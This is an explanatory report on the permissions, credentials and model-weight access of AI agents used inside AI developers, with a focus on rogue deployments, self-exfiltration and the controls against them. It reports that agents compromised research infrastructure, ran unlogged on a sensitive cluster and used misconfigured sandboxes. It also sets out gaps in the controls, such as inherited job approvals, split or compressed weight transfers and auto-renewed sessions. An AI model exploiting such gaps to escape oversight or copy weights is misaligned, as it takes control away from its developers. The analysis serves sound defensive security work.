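# Credentials, permissions and weight access of AI agents used inside the companies that build them

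## What does it mean for an AI agent to have access inside its developer?

Companies that build large AI models also use them for their own work. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), the company's staff used its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, for coding, data generation, model training and security, in some settings without frequent human involvement. A developer's use of its own model on its own systems is usually called internal deployment. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation Apollo Research, reserves the term for systems that only the developer can use. The wider sense is more practical because a model remains in use on the company's systems after customers get access to it. Anthropic's staff, for example, continued to use Mythos Preview while a small group of outside customers also had access.

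An agent that works inside its developer works on the code and clusters that the company uses to train its models, and on the storage that holds the model files. How much harm it could do there, by mistake or against the company's wishes, depends on what it can reach. Access depends on several machines and accounts, so an agent can have partial access. The easiest way to see these machines and accounts is to follow one request through the system.

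### One request, step by step

Suppose a developer runs a nightly job that loads the newest version of a model, asks it a few hundred test questions and records the score. One morning an engineer finds that the job has crashed and asks a coding agent to find and fix the fault.

Her message goes first to a scaffold (often called a harness), an ordinary program that sends text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) lists the contents of that text for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent: general instructions, the available tools, a note on which folders the agent may write to and whether it may use the network, the current folder and, last, the engineer's message.

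The scaffold sends all this over the network to an inference server, a machine that runs the trained model and sends back its reply as text. The server holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training. Developers guard the weights because anyone who has them and suitable hardware can run the model.

That reply either answers the engineer or requests a tool call, such as a command that prints the end of the crash log. The model "never runs anything on its own", according to Anthropic's guide for programmers, *How tool use works*. The scaffold runs the command, adds the output to the text so far and sends the full text to the inference server again. If the log shows that the script looks for a file under an old name, the model might next request the script's contents, then an edit, then a test run, and write the engineer a closing message once the test succeeds. A single request can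 involve hundreds of tool calls, as Bolin notes. An agent, then, is a model with tools that let it act over many steps.

*aiAuthZ* (2026), a proposal for checking what agents may do, describes the tool call as "the point at which text becomes action". An agent makes all its changes to the company's systems through tool calls.

### Where the model runs and where its commands run

The inference server and the machine that runs the commands are usually different computers. Wiesen explains in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Codex runs commands on the engineer's laptop while the model runs in the cloud. A developer can also split inference between servers. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) sketches a research design in which one server receives the prompt and turns it into tokens, the units of text that a model processes,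 and another runs the model on specialised chips. Only the second server receives the weights.

Running on a server therefore does not give a model permissions on that server. The inference server uses the weights to compute text and sends that text out. Unless its software has a flaw, it does not run the text as commands. If the model in the example requests a list of files, the scaffold lists the files on the engineer's laptop. A request to open the folder with the model's own weights would fail because the laptop has no such folder.

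An agent's permissions depend on the identity under which its tools act. A permission is an action that a system allows a given identity to take on a given resource, such as reading one folder or starting jobs on one cluster. Codex "runs with the permissions of a real user by default", Wiesen writes, so without further limits its commands could do anything the engineer's own commands can. To narrow this on Windows, his team at OpenAI had Codex create two extra accounts on the laptop for the agent's commands. The firewall blocks one account from the network and lets the other through. Before such a command can write to a file, Windows also checks that both the account and at least one entry on a short list of further identities have permission. The same model on the same inference server can therefore reach the internet or not, depending on which account the scaffold uses to start a command.

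Keeping the agent's commands and model weights on separate machines is an engineering choice, though, and some kinds of work undo it. The nightly job loads a model to test it, so the machine that runs the job needs that model's weights. When the agent reruns the job there, its commands run on a machine that holds weights, possibly those of the model that drives the agent. The agent can still read the weights file only if the identity it acts under has permission, but the file is no longer also protected by being absent from the machine, as it was when the agent worked on the laptop.

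### From a permission on paper to effective access

A credential is a secret or token that proves an identity to a system, such as a password, a key, or the session token that a browser keeps after login. In the example, the script uses a key from the job's settings to fetch its test questions from the company's storage service. The service looks up the permissions of the identity tied to that key, then returns the questions.

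*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that a system must establish both which credential an agent uses and "whose authority is exercised, for what task". The nightly job could run under at least three identities. One is the engineer's. Another is the scaffold's, if it has its own; *aiAuthZ* gives the scaffold a token that "never represents a user". The command may also pass through a tool server, a separate program that offers agents a service such as database search. Tool servers act in their own execution context and often hold the credentials themselves, according to *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (2026). The storage service may then receive only the tool server's identity, whose permissions can be much broader than the engineer's.

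The term "affordance" covers more than "permission". Stix and colleagues take it from Sharkey and colleagues (2024), who used it for the resources and opportunities in an AI system's environment that let it affect the world. The cluster that runs the nightly job is an affordance, and so is a password that a colleague left in an old settings file, even though nobody meant the agent to have it.

An agent's effective access is everything it can reach through chains of permissions, including things nobody explicitly granted it. The engineer gave her agent one folder of code and permission to rerun one job. But the job runs under its own account, which must be able to read model weights because the job loads them. If the agent can change the script and start the job without anyone's review, it can do anything that account can do, including read the weights.

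*Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "ambient authority" for what tools inherit from the environment they run in: credentials, the right to execute commands, connections to internal services and the ability to change shared data. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* page for programmers likewise warns that code from an agent can use the files, credentials and network available to its environment.

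### Code, compute, credentials and weights

A company can give an agent four rather different things, and the nightly job happens to call for all of them.

| What the agent gets | Its use in the nightly job | What it does not bring by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Code | Reading the script and correcting the faulty line | Any means of running the script |
| Compute | Rerunning the job on the cluster's processors | Data or models that the job's account cannot open |
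| Credentials | Fetching the test questions from storage | Permissions beyond those of the identity that the credential proves |
| Weights | Loading the model under test | Hardware on which to run the model |

An agent can have one of these without another. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview used computing resources as an autonomous agent but had no permission to manage access controls. The kind of permission also matters. An agent that can read training code can learn how the company builds its models, and if it can also merge its own changes, it can alter the next model. Stix and colleagues warned that agents inside a developer might come to hold read, write and execute permissions over their own or their successors' weights and oversight mechanisms. They were describing a possibility, because in April 2025 they could find no public evidence of what companies allowed.

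Access to weights can mean using them or possessing a copy. Every agent uses weights, because an inference server computes its replies from them. Permission to send requests to that server does not include permission to copy the weights file, and the requests pass through whatever logging and checks the company has placed there. Someone who can read the file and has enough compute can run the model without those checks.

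### Loss of control and rogue deployments

People use the term "loss of control" in several ways. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), also from Apollo Research, found too little agreement for a common definition in either the AI literature or other safety-critical industries. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), refers to risks from people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines the term more narrowly, requiring that AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this definition.

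Suppose security staff discover an unauthorised copy of a model after an hour and switch it off. The company could not direct the copy during that hour, which comes close to the European wording. But the company regained control easily, so the stricter definition does not apply. The stricter definition is more useful for thinking about access because it separates the final outcome from the steps that might lead to it.

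Some forms of loss of control do not depend on an agent's permissions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes passive loss of control, in which people hand over important decisions out of trust or competitive pressure, from active loss of control, in which AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. Permissions affect the active kind most directly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists them as one of three features of a system's environment that affect the risk.

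Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, calls one possible step towards such an outcome a "rogue deployment". His *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* defines this as a deployment of a model "where the safety measures are absent". By safety measures he means whatever the developer applies to every use of the model, including use by its own staff, to prevent harm. Examples include a second, more trusted model that reviews the first one's work, and security that makes the weights hard to steal.

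Shlegeris then sorts AI catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment. In those that don't, the safety measures stay in place but fail to catch the harm, as when a model sabotages safety research and staff come to believe that an unsafe model is safe. In the others, something goes wrong while the measures are in place that lets a rogue deployment start, and the rogue deployment then causes the catastrophe. An escape from the datacentre is only the first of these two steps. To argue that a dangerous model is safe to use, a developer must therefore defend two claims about the period when the measures apply, namely that the model will cause no catastrophe and that no rogue deployment will start. People often leave the second claim to the security team. Shlegeris thinks safety researchers should also take responsibility for it, because agents that do engineering inside a developer will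 probably need affordances that could also be used to start a rogue deployment.

A rogue deployment is external when the weights leave the company and someone, or the model itself, runs them on hardware the developer does not control. If the model copies its own weights out, this is called self-exfiltration. An internal rogue deployment runs on the developer's own machines. Shlegeris suspects that this kind may be much harder to prevent, since the weights need not cross the company's network boundary. Internal rogue deployments could also vary enormously in size. He imagines examples ranging from a model that diverts compute from a training run with a budget of 100 GPU-hours (GPUs are the chips on which most large models run) to one that uses most of a datacentre without anyone noticing.

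People can set up a rogue deployment too. An employee might run an unmonitored copy for private gain, or skip a safety step out of laziness. Senior managers might want one to use in a power struggle, and hackers who cannot get the weights out might run a copy inside the company and use it remotely. The following sections cover only rogue deployments that the model sets up, because those are the ones limited by the agent's own access.

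If the agent in the nightly-job example deleted the test data while its session still ran under the company's safety measures, it would do damage, but this would not be a rogue deployment. If it used the job's access to weights and processors to start a second copy outside those measures, that copy would be a rogue internal deployment, even though no file had left the company. The definition does not require the agent to have a hidden plan. Anthropic thought it possible, though unlikely, that Mythos Preview would set up an unmonitored deployment simply to get round a limit on its permissions.

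## What access do agents inside AI developers have today?

Outsiders cannot look up what an agent inside an AI company may read, change or start. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) analyses the risks of a coding agent inside an invented, generic developer, because a definitive assessment would need operational data that is not public. The public evidence consists of risk reports, engineering posts and usage figures, nearly all from the companies themselves. Anthropic's documents describe access fairly directly, while OpenAI's mostly describe how much its staff use agents, which is indirect evidence of access.

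### Anthropic from April to August 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic described Mythos Preview as "occasionally granted relatively sensitive internal access", a description that does not specify which systems or permissions were involved. In the same document, Anthropic examined six routes to serious harm, including self-exfiltration, a lasting rogue internal deployment and the poisoning of future models' training data. It concluded that the model had the opportunity to perform most of the actions involved, and that limits on what the model could access and do were not enough on their own to rule out any of the six routes. Anthropic rated the overall risk as very low partly because it judged that the model was unlikely to attempt such actions and that monitoring and security would probably stop it if it did.

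Mythos Preview's access depended on how it was being used, and could be considerable when an engineer used it for everyday work. For training and evaluation, Anthropic ran it in sandboxes, closed-off environments that were not supposed to have general access to the company's cluster. In everyday work, the most autonomous agents had either a sandbox or an automatic check that could block an action before it took effect, and people reviewed changes to shared code.

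*How we contain Claude across products*, an Anthropic engineering post from May 2026, says that a year earlier the company would have rejected giving Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May that level of access was "routine", and Anthropic considered its developers more productive for it. This is compatible with the word "occasionally" in the April document, since an agent may be able to take down a service without being able to read weights or change anyone's permissions.

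Anthropic's next full risk report, published in August, covered February to July 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes and discusses it at length in *Anthropic Risk Report*. In the report, Anthropic disclosed "Model 2", which it planned to use only internally and rated as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, the strongest model it had released. Anthropic deployed Model 2 first in the parts of the company with better controls, then more widely. A new model's access could therefore depend on how well Anthropic could monitor it in a given part of the company, as well as on the task.

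Code review may have changed too. By August the automated reviews ran on another of the company's models, Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most of the reviewing. The evidence for this is thin, since an AI reviewer can work alongside a human one. If he is right, an important limit on coding agents has weakened since April, because needing another model's approval for a change is quite different from needing a person's.

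The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic let an instance of Mythos 5 see internal Slack channels, documents and the codebase so that it could review the company's August 2026 risk report before publication. Such a review needs only read access, but to an unusually wide range of material. By contrast, the risk report disclosed a case in which an agent worked without logging on a cluster that held very sensitive resources, which *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) on the blog ai.rud.is discusses.

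Anthropic has also restricted some access. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from the end of August, reports that for several weeks the company paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for unreleased models. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score.) Anthropic also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. Its staff had found sandboxes with faulty settings that models had used, although none of these faults had compromised an outside system. The April wording that sandboxes were "not supposed to" have general cluster access was therefore prudent, because it described the intended design, which can differ from the actual settings.

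### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026) classifies the work researchers give to agents. In January, most of it was writing code for research and infrastructure. By August, all types of work had grown, with notable increases in technical help and in monitoring training jobs and other experiments. High-level planning remained a minimal part of the work. People still set priorities, judged which results to pursue and decided whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

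That last point concerns authority, which is different from access. A company can allow only managers to decide whether to start a large training run, while an agent holds credentials that would let it start one. OpenAI says who makes the decision but does not describe the permissions that would enforce this rule.

The post gives more detail about two occasions when the company cut access. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training. A container is a packaged environment where a program runs with its own files and settings, and an agent's commands can run inside one during training. OpenAI restored the service with significant additional restrictions. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company required staff to run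 the model in higher-security research environments.

In the following week, the number of processors allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59.2%. The allocation to other classes of model rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. OpenAI interprets this as researchers moving work to models outside the new limits, and some researchers described doing so. The figures measure compute for training and experiments, so they are only indirect evidence about agents' permissions, but they suggest that a restriction tied to one model can leave the total amount of work on the cluster almost unchanged.

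There is much less to report about Google DeepMind and Meta. The most useful collection of company figures is *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a policy report from Apollo Research. Its figures on the scale of internal use all come from Anthropic and OpenAI. *Handoff* cites a Google DeepMind roadmap on controlling agents and a Meta safety report, but takes no figures on internal access from either. It argues for disclosure and does not survey it, so the lack of figures is weak evidence about what the two companies have disclosed. Both companies appear in its list of 2026 incidents that began with internally deployed systems, so both evidently run such systems.

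### How much the companies use their agents

In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time, according to company figures collected by Pistillo and colleagues. By November, Claude had written more than 90% of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. Anthropic also reports that its merges per day grew more than tenfold, until the system that stores and combines code changes became its biggest development bottleneck and the company built a replacement.

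Anthropic also measures who leads the work in its AI research and development, on a scale from 0, where AI has no part in a task, to 5, where AI does the task fully autonomously. At level 4, where "AI leads", the agent completes most of a task from a high-level request while people supervise, correct its course and approve the result. The share of work at that level rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at or above level 3, where agents do large parts of a task under close direction. Anthropic found no measured category of work in which Claude operated fully autonomously.

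OpenAI counts agents' running time instead. In mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour workdays of agent time, or roughly 25 hours, for every workday of human labour. Before June the ratio had been below one. Pistillo and colleagues cite a later OpenAI figure of 5.7 for November. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000.

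All these figures are self-reported, and the two companies measure different things, so the figures cannot be used to rank them. The figures also do not measure access, since an agent could write nearly all of a company's code with only permission to propose changes to one folder at a time. Running time is a rough measure of activity, because Claude sessions spend around 80% of the time waiting for human input, according to another Anthropic figure in the Apollo report.

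If staff spent ten minutes deciding what each of 30,000 agents should be able to access, one round of decisions would take 5,000 hours. At that scale, most agents must get their permissions from defaults, from the engineer who started them or from the job they run under. A default that is slightly too generous then gives thousands of agents more access than they should have.

### Why useful work pulls access upward

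Suppose a training run goes well for a week, then the model's errors begin to rise overnight. An engineer asks an agent to find out why.

The agent first needs the run's logs, to see when the trouble started. If it started just after someone changed the training code, the agent needs the code and its history. If the code hadn't changed, the cause may be the data the model was training on at the time, so the agent needs to read the dataset. To test its best guess, it must restart the run from a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training. That takes processors, permission to start a job and an identity that can load the checkpoint. Permission to pause the original run would also help, because that run is wasting money in the meantime.

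The engineer would see why the agent needs each permission, and she probably has all of them herself. But together they let the agent read code and data, stop a major run and start a job that loads weights. If the investigation lasts all day, the agent's credentials must too. Anthropic said in April that staff often used Mythos Preview for tasks of an hour or a day.

The engineer could keep some of these permissions to herself and carry out the steps at the agent's request. The agent would then have to wait for her. Pistillo and colleagues explain why such waits become harder to tolerate as automation spreads, using Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering. If a fraction *p* of a process becomes *s* times faster and the rest keeps its old speed, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

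$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

If agents work ten times faster than people, raising their share of the process from 50% to 60% increases the overall speed from about 1.8 to 2.2 times the original. Raising it from 90% to 100% increases the speed from about 5.3 to 10 times. The last steps people still do are the approvals and sensitive operations, so a company that has automated most of its research has the strongest incentive to hand those steps to agents.

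The formula assumes that the agents' steps succeed, but at OpenAI people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of the waiting at Anthropic is presumably for new instructions, which extra permissions would not eliminate. Still, staff reports show the pressure to give agents more access. OpenAI's researchers say that agents excel at troubleshooting internal infrastructure, and one team has stopped holding office hours for people with broken experiments. An agent that could see only the engineer's own folder would be little help with such problems.

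Anthropic argues that better training and safeguards have made a failure less likely, while the damage it could do keeps growing with the agents' capabilities and access. As agents take over work that used to need a person or a team, holding them back also means giving up more, and the company thinks the trade-off strongly favours adoption if it can make the products safe. This position is coherent, but it relies heavily on estimates of how likely a failure is. The size of the possible damage is easier to establish, because it depends on permissions that the company can list.

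### Access by job

The training-run example combines several jobs that need different access and that a company could give to separate agents. In the table below, the middle column lists the access each job seems to need, inferred from what the work involves. The last column gives the published evidence that agents do the job.

| Job | Access the work calls for | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|
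| Editing code | Reading and changing a code folder, and a place to run tests | Claude wrote over 90% of Anthropic's merged code by November 2026 (Pistillo and colleagues) |
| Running experiments | Compute, permission to start jobs, datasets and often checkpoints | Monitoring runs is among the uses that grew notably during 2026 (OpenAI) |
| Operating infrastructure | Service logs and permission to stop, restart or reconfigure services and jobs | Access sufficient to take down an internal service is routine (Anthropic) |
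| Generating training data | Use of a model, and permission to add to a dataset | Heavy use of Mythos Preview for data generation (Anthropic) |

A code change proposed by an agent has no effect on shared systems until a person or an automated process accepts it, so editing code is not clearly the most powerful of the four, even though agents do so much of it. The main limit on a coding agent is the quality of that review. Once accepted, a change may run with the permissions of many other jobs, as in the nightly-job example.

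Infrastructure work has no such pause, because a command to stop a job takes effect at once. Anthropic disclosed that Mythos Preview twice accidentally deleted large numbers of cluster jobs in its early months of use. Those accidents are the clearest public evidence that some of the company's agents had permission to control jobs in bulk.

An agent that runs experiments comes closest to having access to the weights, because its commands may run on a machine that stores them. A developer can avoid this by having the agent send its request to a separate service that runs the experiment and returns only the scores. Without such a service, whether the agent can access the weights depends largely on how they are protected.

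Generating training data needs the fewest permissions. An agent can do it with no network connection, no control over jobs and no view of the codebase. But its output is used to train a later model, which may have much wider access than the agent. A company that ranked its agents by permissions alone would put this one near the bottom, even though Anthropic lists poisoned training data as one of six routes to serious harm.

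### Who decides what an agent may do?

The generic company that Carlucci and colleagues devised helps show how these permissions fit together. They reconstructed it from public documents, mainly those of Anthropic and OpenAI, and filled the gaps with their own assumptions. It does not describe any real developer.

At least some agents in this company are restricted in what they can run. They can immediately run commands that begin with an entry on an approved list. Other commands usually need a person's approval, and a person usually reviews an agent's code before it is merged into the shared codebase. Software monitors the logs of agents' work and passes a minority of cases to people for closer study. Some combination of network limits, hardware keys and approval by several people protects the weights and other sensitive resources. If Mowshowitz is right about what has happened at Anthropic,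 the assumption about human review is the most likely to change.

Carlucci and colleagues reviewed the public safety frameworks, risk reports and regulations to find out who operates each control, on whose instructions and with what feedback. They listed about 50 questions about completeness and consistency. The documents are fairly detailed about the mechanisms that enforce access rules, such as sandboxes and approved lists, but they contain little about the people who write the rules and don't name anyone who sets access policy as a whole.

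Agents' permissions can accumulate without anyone reviewing them as a whole. If a team adds one command to the approved list each week, always for a good reason, such as approvals slowing its agents down, it will have added 52 after a year. Reviewers may have looked at individual code changes throughout, but nobody was assigned to assess what an agent can do with all 52 commands together. This has been called cumulative policy drift. Unless the policy has a named owner, an outsider cannot tell whether anyone checks for it.

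In the public documents, Carlucci and colleagues also found someone who can temporarily widen a model's deployment before an audit, but no one with the matching authority to narrow it. They do not claim that no such person exists, since a company may well have internal owners it has never mentioned. Their method also involves considerable judgement, and they accept that other analysts could draw the same company differently. OpenAI's restrictions in July and August show that at least one developer can narrow access quickly when it has to.

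More disclosure would settle some of this. Pistillo and colleagues point out that reports on new models describe each model at release but not how the developer organises its research. Companies disclose anything further voluntarily and sporadically, in units they choose themselves. Pistillo and colleagues want developers to report which affordances and permissions agents can use without human approval, starting with the compute that agents can allocate at their own discretion and their access to training runs and evaluations. Developers have reasons for some secrecy, and Anthropic redacted parts of its April document where it thought the details would help people misuse its models or reveal commercial secrets. A count of agents by type of permission would reveal much less than a description of the systems. The current figure of 30,000 agents does not distinguish those that can edit a single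 folder from those that can start a job that loads weights.

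## Who can touch the weights, and what protects them?

A company stores a trained model's weights in a set of very large files and loads them into the memory of its chips to run the model. Permissions can apply to the files, to loading them, and to the running model, and each gives the holder different powers. For example, an agent may be able to start a job that loads the weights without being able to open the files itself, or may be able to open the files but not change them.

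### From sending text to replacing the model

The table separates five kinds of access. Its entries are inferences from what the work involves.

| Access | Work that needs it | What the holder could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sending text to the model through an interface | Coding, generating data, many tests | Use the model's abilities, subject to the interface's logging and checks |
| Requesting fine-tuning or internal readings through a service | Adapting a model to a task, studying how it computes an answer | Change how a version of the model behaves, or learn how it works, without receiving the weights |
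| Starting jobs that load the weights | Training runs, tests of new checkpoints, experiments on the model itself | Run the model on the company's chips and, with control of the job's code, use the weights in any way the job's account allows |
| Reading the weight files | Moving checkpoints between clusters, setting up inference servers | Make a copy and, with suitable hardware, run it without the company's checks |
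| Changing or replacing the weight files | Saving checkpoints during training, putting a new version into service | Alter or destroy a model that other people and agents rely on |

A developer can shut off access to a model it hosts, but it can't cut off someone who has the weight files and their own hardware to run them. In April 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos*, a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors reached the model without authorisation and shared access with colleagues. The group gave it simple tasks, such as building websites, so that Anthropic would not notice them and shut off their access.

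Access through a service can still be powerful. Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model, usually with a much smaller set of examples. In May 2025 Anthropic warned that it would probably be easy to remove a model's safeguards this way, so a model might fail its safety tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. If an internal fine-tuning service has no checks of its own, an agent could use it to produce a less restricted version of a model without seeing the weights. A service can also collect internal readings, which are the intermediate values a model computes on the way to its answer, and return only the ones a researcher asked for.

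An agent that can start jobs has much more power if it can also rewrite their code, as in the nightly-job example. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a strict way to keep untested code away from the weights. It comes from a non-profit task force that works with security engineers from AI companies. All systems that need direct access to the most sensitive weights would sit in "weight enclaves", isolated parts of the company's network. Training, inference, fine-tuning and research into a model's internal workings would take place there. Only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed could run in an enclave, and nobody could write and run code there interactively. Research experiments carried out by AI models would run outside the enclaves, in confined environments with few privileges. For example, the most capable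 model could send a plan for an experiment out of the enclave for weaker models to carry out.

This would slow down some of the work described earlier. An agent investigating a failing training run could still read the logs and propose a fix, but it could not try the fix on the real checkpoint until the new code had been tested and signed.

Write access to weights needs its own protection because an attacker can use it without taking any data out of the company. If someone replaces the file that an inference server loads, every agent using that server gets the altered model. Anthropic reported in 2025 that, for code repositories containing weights or security infrastructure, it required extra reviews of some changes, cryptographic signatures, and a named team responsible for critical parts. It also used Claude to help review routine changes.

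### Limits on copying weights out

In April 2026 Anthropic listed ten notable controls that protect its weights. Two of them, egress limits and storage restrictions, apply only to copies of the weights that leave.

An egress limit caps how much data can leave a protected network in a given time. Weight files are enormous compared with the text that a model writes, so a cap can slow the theft of weights severely while ordinary replies still get through. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections*, from May 2025, adds that unusual traffic can alert security systems, which can then block the transfer. (ASL-3 is the third level on the company's own scale of safety standards.)

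The shortest possible transfer time *t* is the size of the weights *S* divided by the maximum rate *R*:

$$t = \frac{S}{R}$$

Anthropic calls its weights "multi-terabyte" without giving a size or a transfer rate, so the following figures are only illustrative. Transferring two terabytes would take about 5.6 hours at 100 megabytes a second, or about 23 days at 1 megabyte a second.

The lower rate gives security staff 23 days to notice the transfer instead of one night, but it does not stop the copying by itself. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and hoped eventually to make rates so low that copying the weights undetected would be very difficult, even for an attacker who had already compromised much of its network. In April 2026, it claimed only that the limits made large-scale copying "more time-consuming and detectable".

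Compression reduces *S*. If someone shrank the two terabytes to a quarter of their size, the transfer at 1 megabyte a second would take just under six days. Strong compression usually discards information, so the smaller version might work less well, but it might still be worth stealing. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) treats this as a serious problem for egress limits and considers making weights harder to compress as one of several defences. A company should therefore base its limit on the smallest version of the model that would still be useful to a thief.

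Splitting a two-terabyte transfer into pieces does not shorten the 23 days it takes if the cap covers all data leaving the network. If the cap applies to each connection separately, ten simultaneous connections would cut the time to 2.3 days. Splitting can also make each day's traffic look ordinary, so the company must track the total leaving over weeks as well as limit the speed. A cap on the total limits theft whatever method the attacker uses. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) notes that if only 10 gigabytes leave a datacentre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes of data.

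The lowest workable cap depends on how much text has to leave. Suppose 30,000 agents, the number at work at Anthropic at any one time in August 2026, each produced 50 tokens a second at four bytes per token. Together they would need 6 megabytes a second, and at that rate two terabytes could leave in just under four days. If the company compressed the text to a fifth of its size, it could lower the cap to 1.2 megabytes a second and extend the time to about 19 days. Compression can therefore also help the defender, though these figures are illustrative too. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* points out that text is generally easier to compress than weights. The paper also sketches a stricter arrangement, in which the most capable model only answers questions from a weaker one within a tight limit on data, and the weaker model writes the full text.

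The location of the limit also matters, because a limit at the outer edge of the company's network has no effect on a copy that moves between internal clusters. Thiergart and colleagues would put the limit at the edge of each weight enclave and enforce it in hardware, so that it still holds if other defences fail. They assume that the models are much larger than the outputs that have to cross the boundary, and would require different controls otherwise. The limit would be a serious burden for companies that train one model across several sites, because the sites must exchange large amounts of data. Anything above the limit would have to travel on encrypted physical media, and Thiergart and colleagues accept in their draft that this might make such training infeasible.

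Storage restrictions limit where weights can be copied rather than how fast. Anthropic uses its cloud provider's access policies to prevent anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. This rule doesn't block copying weights to another folder inside the perimeter, although other permissions may.

### Controls on reaching the weights

Other controls on the list can affect both copying of the weights and their use inside the company. How well these controls work against an agent depends on where the agent runs and whose identity it uses.

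Under two-party approval, a second employee must agree before someone gets access to weights. In the procedure Anthropic described in 2025, the employee authenticates with a physical security key, gives a reason and gets the second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. This makes a single stolen account harder to misuse, whether to copy the model or to run it.

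Anthropic's account concerns requests by employees, but automated jobs also need weights, such as the nightly test in the earlier example, which loads a model while everyone is asleep. Presumably someone approved the job's account once, and that approval covers every later run. An agent that can change the job's code could then use the old approval without making a request that anyone could refuse. Anthropic has not described how its rule treats such accounts, so this gap is likely but unconfirmed. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise sensitive operations on weights, at least one of them a specially vetted custodian. A company could enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key so that neither person can use it alone.

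Network segmentation separates parts of the network that differ in sensitivity. An agent whose commands run on an engineer's laptop cannot directly copy the weights or start a job with them if the laptop cannot connect to the machines that hold them. Anthropic runs automatic tests on new infrastructure code where appropriate, for example to check that two machines that should not exchange traffic cannot do so. Segmentation protects the weights much less once an agent has a legitimate job inside the protected part of the network.

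Privileged cloud identities at Anthropic must authenticate again every hour, so a thief who steals a session has at most an hour to use it. At 1 megabyte a second, the thief could copy 3.6 gigabytes in that time, less than 0.2% of the two terabytes in the example. The same limit applies to someone who wants to use the weights in place rather than copy them. But an agent on a day-long task may need its access renewed many times. If the engineer has to touch a security key each time, she has a chance to notice that something is wrong. If software renews the session automatically, the hourly limit still protects against stolen credentials but does little to restrain the agent.

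Anthropic also rejects requests for sensitive resources if they come from outside approved network locations, even when the credentials are valid, so that a stolen token won't work on an attacker's own computers. An agent on the company's cluster is probably already in an approved location, so this check would rarely stop it. The check would matter for an agent that held a powerful credential but ran its commands outside those locations.

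Most of the remaining controls, such as hardware login keys, a list of approved devices, and a list of programs allowed on employees' machines, protect against phishing, unknown laptops and malware. They do less to restrict a company's own coding agent, which the company has installed on approved devices. Central security monitoring applies more widely and can flag suspicious activity by outside attackers or agents, but someone has to act on the alert.

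Anthropic rated weight security, taken together with its other blocking measures and later review of the model's activity, as a weak mitigating factor against self-exfiltration by its own model, though it judged any single attempt somewhat unlikely to succeed. It did not list weight security among the factors against a persistent rogue internal deployment, which makes sense because such a deployment might use weights that an inference server had already loaded.

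### Does an agent count as a sophisticated insider?

Anthropic designed these protections to stop most non-state attackers, such as criminal groups and corporate spies, as well as unsophisticated insiders. It left out of scope "sophisticated insiders" and state attackers who can, for example, exploit new chains of previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic wrote that defending against these two groups would take more investment in security than it had yet made.

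The word "sophisticated" is misleading because the definition depends on access, not skill. It covers any insider who has lasting access to the systems that process weights or is allowed to request temporary access to them. A new engineer who is allowed to request to open a checkpoint would qualify, but an expert hacker in the accounts department with no such access would not.

Anthropic has not said whether the definition covers agents, so any answer is an inference. The definition appears in a footnote to the words "internal employees" in the company's 2025 standard, which suggests that the drafters had people in mind. But the test can be applied to any identity on the network.

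Sending text to a model presumably doesn't meet the definition. Every inference server processes weights, so if it did, every customer with an account would have the access of a sophisticated insider. A coding agent confined to one folder on a laptop therefore falls outside the definition. The agent that can rewrite and rerun the nightly job seems to fall inside it, because its commands run on a machine that has loaded a model's weights. A harder case is an agent that works under the identity of an engineer who is allowed to request access. The agent cannot press her security key, but if she has already obtained permission for the afternoon, her session may cover its commands too.

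Some agents inside a developer probably have the access of sophisticated insiders, and Anthropic's stated scope offers no assurance against them. The controls still help, because a colleague can refuse a request from the engineer working with such an agent, and an egress limit slows every transfer regardless of who starts it. Anthropic noted that Mythos Preview's occasional sensitive access increased the risk of exposing sensitive data. Thiergart and colleagues more explicitly treat misaligned or compromised models as "a distinct form of insider threat". They expect defences against states to help a great deal, but they left measures specific to misaligned AI for later versions.

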